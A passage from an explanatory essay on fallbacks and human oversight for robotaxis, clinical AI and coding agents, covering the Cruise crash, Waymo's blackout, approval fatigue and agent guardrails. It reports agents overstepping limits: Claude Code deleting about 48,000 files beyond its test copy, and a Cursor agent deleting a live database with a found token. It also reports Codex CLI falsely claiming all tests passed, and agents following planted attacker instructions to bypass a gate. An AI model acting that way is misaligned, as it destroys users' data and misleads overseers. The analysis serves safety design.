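The mildest response is to reject the output and try again. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the car-wash question right in 6 of 20 trials with the long prompt, so a system with a checker that recognised wrong answers would need three or four tries on average to get a right one. Retrying would probably waste time with the prompt that never produced a right answer.

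A system can also hold the last good value. If a camera frame is corrupt, a car can keep using the object positions from the previous frame. Those positions soon go out of date, so a held value needs an expiry time.

For longer faults, the system can switch to a simpler function, like the backup controllers in Simplex designs. It can also slow down, stop or hand over to a person.

Many systems combine these responses. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, sorted malfunctions into five degraded states, listed in a filing to California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024).

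| State | What is wrong | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A minor fault that creates no hazard | Keep working until the end of the shift |
| 2 | A tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and return to the depot |
| 3 | A fault that puts the car's ability to drive at risk | Pull over at a safe place by the roadside |
| 4 | Loss of part of the main driving system | Slow gradually on the secondary system and stop away from high-risk areas such as intersections |
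| 5 | Loss of the whole main driving system | Stop quickly in the current lane |

The more capability a car has lost, the sooner it stops and the worse its stopping place may be. The car enters these states only when it detects a malfunction, so a gross error may not trigger any of them.

### Where stopping is safe

In automated vehicles, a fallback usually aims for a minimal risk condition. SAE J3016, the document that defines the levels of driving automation, describes this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite the name, the risk doesn't have to be as low as possible.

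The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, says he has spent four years pushing for a minimum standard in the definition. He thinks a car should arguably count as level 3 if it simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't. Level 3 cars rely on a person to take over, while level 4 cars must reach a minimal risk condition by themselves.

A warehouse robot moving at 2 m/s can stop in about a metre, and people can usually walk around it. On a motorway, a driver approaching a stopped car at 30 m/s needs about 120 m to stop, assuming 1.5 seconds to react and braking at 6 m/s². Every driver who comes up behind the car has to notice it in time. An aircraft has to keep flying until it reaches a runway.

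After any single failure, a fail-operational system must still have enough sensing, computing, power and control to reach a safe state. For a car, this usually means a second computer with its own power supply, and a second way to brake and steer.

The backup's reliability matters more the longer it has to run. If it fails once in 10,000 hours on average, it has about a 1 in 1.2 million chance of failing during a 30-second pull-over. Over a three-hour flight to the nearest airport, the chance is about 1 in 3,300, which may justify a third system.

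Since copies of a model share its gross errors, the second computer needs an easier job, such as following a pull-over path that the car stored while everything was working and braking for any obstacle the lidar detects. But even pulling over can be dangerous if the car is wrong about its surroundings.

### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were crossing a San Francisco intersection side by side. A woman crossing against the signal had stopped in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which started braking a quarter of a second before hitting her at 18.6 mph. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it set off again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

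Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find out why. Exponent's analysis, which Cruise included in its filing, identified two mistakes:

- **The type of collision.** The software worked out where the car had been hit from what its sensors had tracked just before the impact. Only the woman's raised leg was in the lidars' view, and the software wrongly placed her at the side of the car. It therefore chose to pull over, its response to a less severe side impact, instead of making an emergency stop.
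- **The car's position.** The car was already in the outermost lane, where the pull-over was supposed to end. But the map had the edge of the lane wrong, so the software didn't accept the position and moved the car on.

Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed to the crash. The fallback worked as programmed, but it relied on perception when perception was least reliable, with a person against the bumper and then under the car.

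A much cruder check eventually stopped the car. The woman's legs made a wheel slip, and the mismatch between the wheels' speeds put the car into a degraded state 5.8 seconds after the impact. The car stopped three seconds later. Koopman says it might have dragged her up to 100 feet without this check.

Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving. Koopman argues that it should have waited for them, and that no car should move after a collision until the system knows where every pedestrian is, including anyone underneath. He suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to clear the road quickly because of publicity about earlier cars blocking traffic.

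Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which covers 950 driverless systems, estimates that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the rule of three, even showing that the rate was below 1 in 10 million miles would have taken 30 million miles without such a collision. Cruise changed the software so that a car in the same situation would stay where it was.

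### The San Francisco blackout

Staying still is usually sensible for one car whose guardrail has tripped, but it can block a city if hundreds of cars do it on the same day. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it's safe to go, and wait for the answer.

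This worked most of the time. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage began at 1:09 pm and peaked about two hours later, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). But Waymo (2026) told the state regulator that from about 5 pm it was receiving far more requests than usual. Answers slowed, some cars sat waiting at intersections, and Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 pm.

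Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They recorded 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, though Waymo says some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Over 96% ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, says someone had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases.

The surge also affected the arrangements for dealing with stuck cars. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) records 31 calls from emergency dispatchers to Waymo's hotline, including one that lasted 53 minutes, most of it spent on hold. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo suspended the service. Emergency workers had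 to move some of the cars themselves, on a day when the city received about 40% more emergency calls than usual.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The local news site The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants. Its fleet had over 2,500 cars at the time, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*.

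A fallback to remote staff can seem to have ample capacity and still fail. As a made-up example, suppose 800 cars share 20 remote staff, and each request takes a minute to answer. On a normal day, each car sends a request about once every two hours, which is about seven requests a minute across the fleet. If the requests are independent, more than 20 cars will need help at once less than 0.001% of the time.

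In a blackout, each of the 800 cars might send a request after every 10 minutes of driving. The staff can answer only 20 requests a minute, so the queue grows until each car waits 30 minutes for every 10 it drives. At any moment, 600 cars are standing still. Doubling the staff would still leave 400 cars waiting, but reducing the requests to one per hour of driving would almost eliminate the queue.

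Some of Waymo's changes are meant to reduce the number of requests to staff. Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there need less confirmation, and a sudden rise in requests about dark signals triggers an alert. Staff may also need to answer requests from particular cars first, since Smith noticed that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others. Waymo has since introduced a triage system, according to SFCTA.

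Other events can also affect a whole fleet. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) describes cars running out of charge and blocking traffic in San Francisco over the holiday. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that on 18 November 2026, several cars caused traffic jams on flooded streets during a storm, and Waymo paused its service. This time Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. That probably limited the disruption, because fewer cars were on the road to block traffic.

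If a fallback relies on shared staff, there have to be enough of them to handle an event that affects every car at once. Otherwise, each car needs a further fallback that it can carry out alone, such as turning into a side street and parking.

### The cost of false alarms

Unnecessary braking can cause crashes. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s brakes hard for no reason, and a driver is following 15 m behind at the same speed. If the driver takes a second to react, their car will travel 20 m before it starts to slow, so it will hit the car in front even if its brakes are just as good.

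In December 2022, NHTSA began investigating three rear-end collisions in which Cruise cars had braked hard while another road user was approaching quickly from behind. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024), which covers 1,194 cars, identifies eight collisions between June 2021 and October 2023 that may have been related to unexpected braking. The possible causes include wrong predictions about the vehicle behind and mistaken reactions to something ahead. Cruise disagreed with NHTSA's conclusion and said that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers do. Even if that's true, the braking may have caused some of these crashes.

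False alarms also pressure developers to weaken a guardrail, as Uber did when it added a one-second braking delay. Waymo is now relaxing the confirmation rule it introduced as a precaution when it had fewer cars. Its cars got through 7,000 dark signals, which suggests that this may be reasonable. But it would help to know how often remote staff told a car not to go, because that is when the rule could have prevented a mistake.

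### Setting the threshold

How sure should a guardrail be before it intervenes? Let p be the probability that the danger is real, M the harm from ignoring a real danger, and F the harm from intervening unnecessarily. If intervening always prevents the harm, it is worthwhile when

p × M > (1 − p) × F

or, rearranged,

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose hitting an obstacle causes 1,000 units of harm and unnecessary hard braking causes 10. The car should then brake hard whenever p, the probability that there is an obstacle, is above about 1%. If slowing gently causes only 0.1 units of harm and prevents half the harm from a real obstacle, it is worthwhile once p is above 0.02%. The car can therefore slow down on weak evidence and brake hard only when the evidence is stronger.

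The right threshold also depends on the situation. For example, F is higher when a lorry is close behind. The calculation is only as accurate as the estimate of p, which may be far too low when the model is confidently wrong.

Engineers can also reduce false alarms by requiring an alarm to persist before the system responds. Suppose a monitor checks ten camera frames a second and has a 1% chance of a false alarm on each. If false alarms were independent, the chance of getting them on three particular frames in a row would be 1 in a million. But successive frames are similar, so false alarms tend to recur. If each has a 50% chance of recurring in the next frame, the chance of three in a row is 1 in 400.

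Requiring an alarm to persist can also make the monitor miss real dangers or respond too late. If the monitor has a 90% chance of detecting a real obstacle in each frame, independently of the other frames, it will detect the obstacle in three given consecutive frames only 73% of the time. Requiring any three out of five frames raises this to 99%, but it can take another 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 20 m/s travels 4 m. Uber's car travelled about 20 m during its one-second delay. It is safer to ease off the accelerator at the first alarm and wait for confirmation only before braking hard.

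### Testing fallbacks that rarely run

A fallback can break without anyone noticing because the system rarely uses it. Suppose a backup part fails at a rate of λ per hour, and engineers test it every T hours and repair any fault they find. On average, a failure happens halfway between two tests, so the part is broken about λT/2 of the time. A backup brake that fails once in 10,000 hours would be broken about 1.5% of the time with a test every 300 hours, but 0.05% of the time with a test before every ten-hour shift.

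Routine tests like this find broken parts but not bad designs. To find design flaws, engineers can deliberately disconnect a camera or delete an obstacle from the software's list, then check that the system reaches a safe state. They also have to test the fallback in unusual situations. After the October 2023 crash, Cruise spent about three weeks running simulations and searching old driving data to estimate how often the fault might recur. It could have run similar simulations before the crash, but only if someone had thought to include a person lying low in front of the car. Koopman quotes Cruise staff using the phrase "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked the woman. He warns developers not to let their own sense of what is reasonable replace systematic safety engineering.

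Companies also need to test what happens when many cars need help at once. SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans that account for fleet size, and exercises to test those plans. Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, told Insurance Journal that companies should meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size.

An emergency on 8 June 2025 gave San Francisco some warning before the blackout. Its dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times, for 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response. A drill in which several hundred simulated cars requested help within ten minutes could have shown how quickly the queue would grow.

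## Can a person be the fallback?

A competent person would recognise almost any gross error at once, but they can be the fallback for a learned component only if they are paying attention, have the right information and act in time. How likely that is depends on which of three jobs they have.

| Role | What the person must notice | Time available | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor, such as the driver of a partly automated car | That the machine has made a mistake, often without any alarm | Seconds | A full view of the road, but usually not what the software has misread |
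| Reviewer, such as a radiologist checking an AI's reading of a scan | A wrong answer among many right ones | Seconds to minutes per case | The original evidence and the machine's answer |
| Remote helper, such as the staff who assist robotaxis | The right answer to a question from the machine | As long as the machine can safely wait | Whatever the machine sends |

A remote helper doesn't have to watch for errors, because the machine sends a request when its confidence is low. This also means the helper gets no request when the machine makes an error with high confidence.

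### Why rare errors are hard to watch for

Two habits weaken human checking. Automation bias is believing a machine's answers too readily, and automation complacency is trusting that the machine hasn't overlooked anything. Knowable Magazine draws this distinction in the case of radiology.

A person's skill at correcting a machine's errors and their alertness to them are both likely to get worse as the machine improves. Suppose a partly automated car makes one dangerous error in every 100 hours of driving. Someone who drives 300 hours a year will have to correct about three a year. If the next version makes one such error in every 10,000 hours, the same driver will face one about every 33 years, with no recent practice and little reason to expect it.

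People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard Medical School, makes this point about breast cancer screening in Diagnostic Imaging (2025). About 0.4% of people screened in North America have the disease.

Making a component more accurate can reduce undetected errors by less than it reduces total errors, because the reviewer may become less careful. If a component errs once in 1,000 outputs and its reviewer misses 20% of the errors, 200 errors per million outputs get through. Suppose a new version errs a tenth as often, but the reviewer relaxes and misses 60%. Then 60 errors per million get through, so undetected errors fall by a factor of about 3 instead of 10.

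### Taking over a car

Most research on drivers as a fallback has studied takeovers after a warning. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the subject and defines takeover time as the interval between the warning and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. It cites an earlier analysis of 520 takeover cases, in which average times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds depending on the study, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Some drivers take much longer than the average, so a system designed around the average would leave them too little time.

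A driver who has touched the brake may also not yet understand the traffic. Many experiments give drivers 7 seconds to take over, but one of the first to do so found that they still had a poor grasp of the situation. Recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds. At 30 m/s, a car travels 210 m in 7 seconds and 450 m in 15, so the software would have to detect its own problem from that far away. If the warning comes very early, drivers may think it's a false alarm.

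A gross error usually comes with no warning. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested 48 drivers in a simulator in which the automation silently failed to deal with six hazards, including a construction zone ahead and a pedestrian stepping out from behind an advertising board. The hazard, or a clue to it, was visible for at least 8 seconds, but drivers failed to take over in 32 of 218 recorded events (15%). They did worse at night and when something hid the hazard at first.

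These drivers had practised a silent failure beforehand and then faced one roughly every five minutes, so they had far more reason to stay alert than drivers on real roads. But nobody can get hurt in a simulator, which may have made them less careful. The operator in the Tempe crash was looking away from the road on a route that Uber's cars had often driven.

### Experts who see a wrong answer

Reviewers have more time than drivers, but the machine's answer can change how they look at the evidence. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eye movements of ten readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas.

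The tool missed the cancer in 14 of the cases. On these, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, reports that the researchers think the readers searched less thoroughly when the AI had not highlighted the right area. The eye tracking supports this only weakly, since the readers' gaze settled 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47.

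False alarms did no such harm. On 14 healthy cases that the AI wrongly marked, the readers correctly cleared 39% with AI and 21% without it. Readers can examine and dismiss a wrong mark, but nothing prompts them to question a missing one. The experiment was small, though, and its readers had little experience with such tools. The AI was also wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than a useful product would be.

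Less experienced readers do follow false alarms. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, asked nine radiologists to look at an AI's findings before the original brain scans. At places the AI had wrongly flagged, novices were certain that no aneurysm was present in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The most experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 both times. But the AI also helped novices find real aneurysms, raising the share they found from 69% to 100%.

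Experience doesn't always give this much protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms. The first ten AI suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among novices. The suggestions came from the experimenters, not a real AI product, so the experiment measures how people respond to advice they believe comes from an AI.

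Training people to be critical isn't enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% of them did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning and the others scored 85%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points.

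People can also notice an error and still go along with it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee doctors who had classified a breast image correctly still changed the patient's treatment plan to fit a wrong AI estimate in 19% of cases. The participants in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, mostly nurses, trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. The paper contrasts them with 223 dermatologists in a 2025 study, who relied little on AI advice of any kind. The problem varies with the task and the profession.

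### The school bus in Austin

Remote helpers know when to pay attention, but they can still give the wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one such case in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026.

At about 7:55 am, in clear daylight, a school bus stopped to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so approaching drivers had to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth vehicle had passed, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the extended stop arms, as did the vehicle behind it, but nobody crashed.

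The car had correctly stopped, which was safe, and requested help because it was uncertain. The human agent's answer then overrode the stop. The NTSB has not yet explained why the agent gave that answer. The car might have driven on anyway had it not requested help. A month earlier, Waymo had recalled its cars for passing school buses after first slowing or stopping, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

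A single answer shouldn't always settle the matter, even if it comes from a reliable helper. Suppose the car's software puts the chance that a school bus is loading at 90%, and remote staff answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After a "no", the chance is still

0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 16%

Waiting another minute behind a bus does very little harm, so a 16% chance that children are crossing is far too high to justify driving on. The car could send the question to a second person, or a checker could keep it stopped while the cameras detect a stop arm. The calculation assumes that the car and the helper make mistakes independently. If the same poor image misleads both, a second opinion based on that image adds little.

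Remote help also assumes that someone is free to answer, which was not always true in the San Francisco blackout.

### Approving an agent's actions

Coding agents often ask their users for permission before they run a command or change a file, so a user may have to review dozens or hundreds of requests a day. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted 93% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported 97%.

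Most commands are harmless, and a perfect reviewer would accept those too, so these figures don't prove that users have stopped reading. They also don't prove that users trust the agent, because *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving.

A better test is whether people notice a bad command. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. The share who rejected it fell from about 17% when it appeared early in a session to about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

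Anthropic published this result to support replacing the requests with an automatic check. The testers were also not working on their own projects, which probably made them less careful. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss most of them.

User review fails partly because approval requests show too little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval. In 31, including some of those 80, the request didn't give users enough information to judge it. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most requests in real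 products show only a raw command on a single line.

### What improves human checking

Planting known errors among real cases, as Anthropic did, is the most direct way to measure how many errors a reviewer misses. Suppose a clinic adds one known cancer to every 200 scans and a radiologist reads 12,000 scans a year. If the radiologist misses 12 of the 60 planted cancers, the estimated miss rate is 20%, give or take about 10 percentage points. Planting might also keep people alert by making errors less rare, but Anthropic's experiment didn't test this. Planting shows only how people handle the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. The clinic must also make sure that nobody acts on a planted case.

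Reviewers can also study the evidence and commit to an answer before they see the machine's. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people interpreted medical images first and then got feedback from an AI. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong, or by 9.6 among students. These losses are fairly small, but nobody in the experiment saw the AI's answer first, so we can't tell from it how much the order helped. RSNA, a radiology society, reports that researchers are still studying whether radiologists should see AI output immediately or only on request. Committing first may also use up the time the AI was supposed to save. In Kim and colleagues' study, the radiologists looked at the AI's findings first and read scans about a quarter faster than they did without the AI.

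A warning about a particular case can direct attention to where it's needed. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors worked through six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9. Since language models often make the same mistakes, the light may be green when ChatGPT is wrong.

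Displays of what a machine perceives or plans can help its supervisors, but can also mislead them. In the driving simulator, some drivers saw boxes around the objects the car had detected, so a missing box could reveal a missed pedestrian. These drivers reported better awareness of the situation than drivers with no display. Others saw only the car's planned path. Their trust in the car rose by 16 points, on a scale where the average was 46, but their awareness did not clearly improve, even though the path could lead straight into the hazard. Neither display had a clear direct effect on how often drivers took over.

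The usual remedy for approval fatigue is to ask less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a system that asks about everything can be less safe than one that asks only about risky steps, because each request uses up some of the reviewer's attention. Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of the benefit. If one action in 200 is dangerous, a reviewer who sees all 200 and reaches the dangerous one late has about a 5% chance of rejecting it. A filter could instead pass on only the ten riskiest actions. Anthropic's automatic check missed 17% of a small set of real actions in which the agent had gone too far. If the filter missed dangerous actions at the same rate, it would pass on the dangerous one 83% of the time. A fresh reviewer rejects about 17% of such commands, so the dangerous action would be stopped about 14% of the time, which is nearly three times as often but still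 poor.

Getting fewer requests doesn't guarantee that people answer them more carefully either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some users wrote standing rules for which actions an agent should ask about. They got fewer requests about out-of-scope actions, but approved more of these actions. Of the 148 out-of-scope actions that the agent carried out, users had personally approved 133.

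It may work better to ask people about something they can judge. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. This difference suggests that people read plans more carefully, although some of the rejections probably reflect users' preferences rather than errors in the plan. A sensible plan can also still contain a dangerous command.

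### Where human review works well

People are good at correcting machines when the error is visible in the evidence and they have time to look. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* reports 86 instances in which most of the radiologists disagreed with the AI, and they were right in 76. This count leaves out any AI errors that most of the radiologists accepted.

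Reviewers may be more sceptical of a machine than of a colleague. In breast screening, two readers often assess each mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that when the first reading was wrong, the second reader had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if that reading came from an AI instead of a person. But overall accuracy was lower with the AI (81% compared with 85%), because the AI raised more false alarms than human first readers.

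Remote helpers do well when the machine has already reached a safe state and the next step needs judgement. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit and slightly injured a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, then stopped almost immediately. NTSB investigators report that a remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. In the Cruise crash, by contrast, the car had started moving again before anyone could intervene.

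Checking a written draft can be easier still, because the draft has no effect until the reviewer signs it. A police officer who reads an AI-drafted report will notice if it says he turned into a frog, but he is much more likely to overlook a wrong street name.

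## How are guardrails built around language models and agents?

A driving checker can use a physics formula to calculate the boundary between safe and unsafe from a few measured quantities. Language models write open-ended text, and no formula separates the thousands of good replies to a customer's complaint from the bad ones. Voting is also awkward because two correct replies rarely match word for word. Agents add another difficulty because they also run commands and use other software, and the same command can be harmless in one folder but disastrous in another.

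Developers have one advantage over car makers because an agent can usually stop safely. If a guardrail holds back a refund for an hour, the customer may be annoyed but nobody gets hurt. Developers use this ability to stop by checking what the model writes and limiting what its output can do.

### Checking what the model writes

Suppose a shop uses a language model to read customers' emails and issue refunds. The shop owes a customer 90.00, but the model enters 9,000. Whether a check stops this error depends on how much information the check has about the correct amount.

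The most reliable check enforces a format. The developer writes a grammar that defines a well-formed output, such as an order number followed by an amount and a currency. As the model writes, software rules out every next token that would break the grammar, so a finished output always has the right form. But the amount can still be wrong, because the grammar allows a refund of 9,000 as well as one of 90. A strict format can even cause errors. If the grammar requires an order number and the email doesn't contain one, the model has to make one up, unless the grammar also allows "unknown".

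Type and range checks test the values themselves. A limit of 500 would stop the refund of 9,000 but not one of 490. A shop that also sells furniture might need a limit of 10,000, which would allow both refunds.

Recalculation is better where trusted data determine the answer. Ordinary code can look up the order, find that the customer paid 90.00 and reject any other amount. It is better still to have the model name only the order and the item and let the code work out the amount, so the model can't enter 9,000. The model can still pick the wrong item, or refund a customer who isn't entitled to anything.

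When the output is a program, developers can test it or prove that it has a given property. Testing checks only the inputs that someone chose, whereas a proof covers every input but establishes only the property that someone wrote down. For example, if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

Tests also miss errors when their author has misunderstood the task, and a coding agent often writes its own tests. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four coding agents small programming tasks and scored the results with hidden tests. One agent, OpenAI's Codex CLI, applied a rule in the project's instructions more widely than Dhuri had intended and made its programs demand a special key with each request, which the hidden tests never sent. In 11 of 36 steps, the agent reported that the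 work was complete and all tests passed, while the program failed more than half of the hidden tests. The agent's own tests did pass, because they assumed the same reading of the rule. Dhuri accepts that this reading was defensible, but a separate test author would have exposed the disagreement.

For factual writing, software can check that each cited source exists and contains the quoted words, which reliably catches invented quotations. Checking whether a passage supports a paraphrased claim usually requires another language model. Neither check catches errors in the source itself. The police report that said an officer turned into a frog might well have passed a check against the body-camera recording, because the recording included the film's soundtrack.

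A second model that reviews the first one's output is the weakest but most flexible check. It can judge tone, relevance or whether an action fits the request without anyone writing a rule. But models make many of the same errors, so the reviewer may approve the answers that most need rejecting. Daniel Vaughan's blog (2026) discusses data on nearly 249,000 code changes on GitHub, which suggest that AI reviewers leave fewer comments when the same product wrote the code. This could be because the code is better or because the reviewer misses the same errors as the model that wrote it.

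A reviewer does better when it has more information than the author's output. OpenAI found that a GPT-5 code reviewer caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could see the whole codebase and run the code. Without careful design, model reviewers produce many unhelpful comments. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found that its first AI reviewer gave vague suggestions and reported syntax errors that did not exist. Cloudflare now runs up to seven specialised reviewers and another agent that coordinates them.

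General content filters are a poor substitute for a command reviewer. *AgentTrust* (2026) points out that such a filter judges a command to erase an entire disk by the surrounding text and doesn't consider that the erasure is irreversible.

### Instructions and enforced limits

An instruction in a prompt, such as "never delete anything without asking", is only more text for the model to take into account. An enforced limit works outside the model. If an agent's database account has no permission to delete, the database rejects every deletion, whatever the agent writes.

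Dhuri also built tasks that offered agents a forbidden shortcut, such as a powerful access token in a file or an old route marked "do not use". In some runs, a gate between the agent and a mock online service blocked a fixed list of requests. The gate was a simple filter with no model in it. Agents tried to get past it in 5 of 90 runs, and it blocked all 11 of their requests. Without the gate, such requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs.

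Some of these attempts were not accidents, because the agents were following instructions that Dhuri had planted as an attacker might. Because of a mistake in the script, agents with a written rule always ran behind the gate on these tasks, so the rule was never tested alone on them. The gate succeeded because Dhuri could list every forbidden request in advance, which is harder in a real company.

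Written rules can also have side effects. The rule that Codex CLI applied too widely came from a one-page instructions file. With that file, the agent's average score on the hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points.

### Limits on what an agent can do

Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the permissions its task requires. An agent that writes sales reports, for example, can use a database account that reads data but can't change it. Broad exceptions easily undo this protection. A Python program can do almost anything, yet OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its internal users let its coding agent run any command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox (the restricted area where the agent normally works).

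Developers can also keep test and live systems separate, so that an agent's mistakes damage only a copy. This works only if the copy is actually separate from the live system. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) describes how Claude Code deleted about 48,000 project files in 103 seconds, although its instructions allowed it to modify only a test copy. The folders contained a Windows directory junction, a link that makes one folder appear inside another, and the agent misread where the copy ended.

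Spending and rate caps limit damage without anyone having to define an error. If the shop caps refunds at 200 each and 2,000 a day, it can lose no more than 2,000 a day on refunds, however badly the model goes wrong. A rate cap also gives people time to notice a mistake. With a cap of 100 files a minute, deleting 48,000 files would have taken eight hours.

A dry run shows what a command would do before it takes effect, for instance by listing the files it would delete. Delayed deletion hides data immediately but erases it only after a waiting period, during which the owner can restore it.

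Backups are the last resort. They need to be stored where the agent's permissions don't extend, and to go back far enough to predate the error. Railway, a company that hosts websites and databases, keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly backups for 27 days and monthly backups for 89 days, according to its documentation page *Backups*. If an agent corrupts a price list and nobody notices for ten days, every daily backup contains the error, and the owner has to restore a weekly one.

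None of these measures can recall an email or a leaked password. For actions like these, the only protection is to stop them beforehand.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental businesses use to manage their bookings. PocketOS's founder described what happened (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*), and its hosting company, Railway, gave its own account (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). Together, they give this sequence:

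1. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's test environment when it came across a credential that didn't match.
2. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, Railway's term for a unit of storage. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It searched for an API token, a key that lets a program give Railway commands, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it gave full access to the account.
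4. It sent one deletion request, and Railway's system carried it out immediately. The volume held the live database.

The deletion took nine seconds. According to Crane, Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, and the most recent backup he could find elsewhere was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect their cars, but the rental businesses had no record of the bookings. Crane spent the day helping those businesses reconstruct them from payment records, calendars and emails.

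| Safeguard | Status | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Token limited to web addresses | Absent | The token could also delete volumes |
| Confirmation before deletion | Absent | One request was enough |
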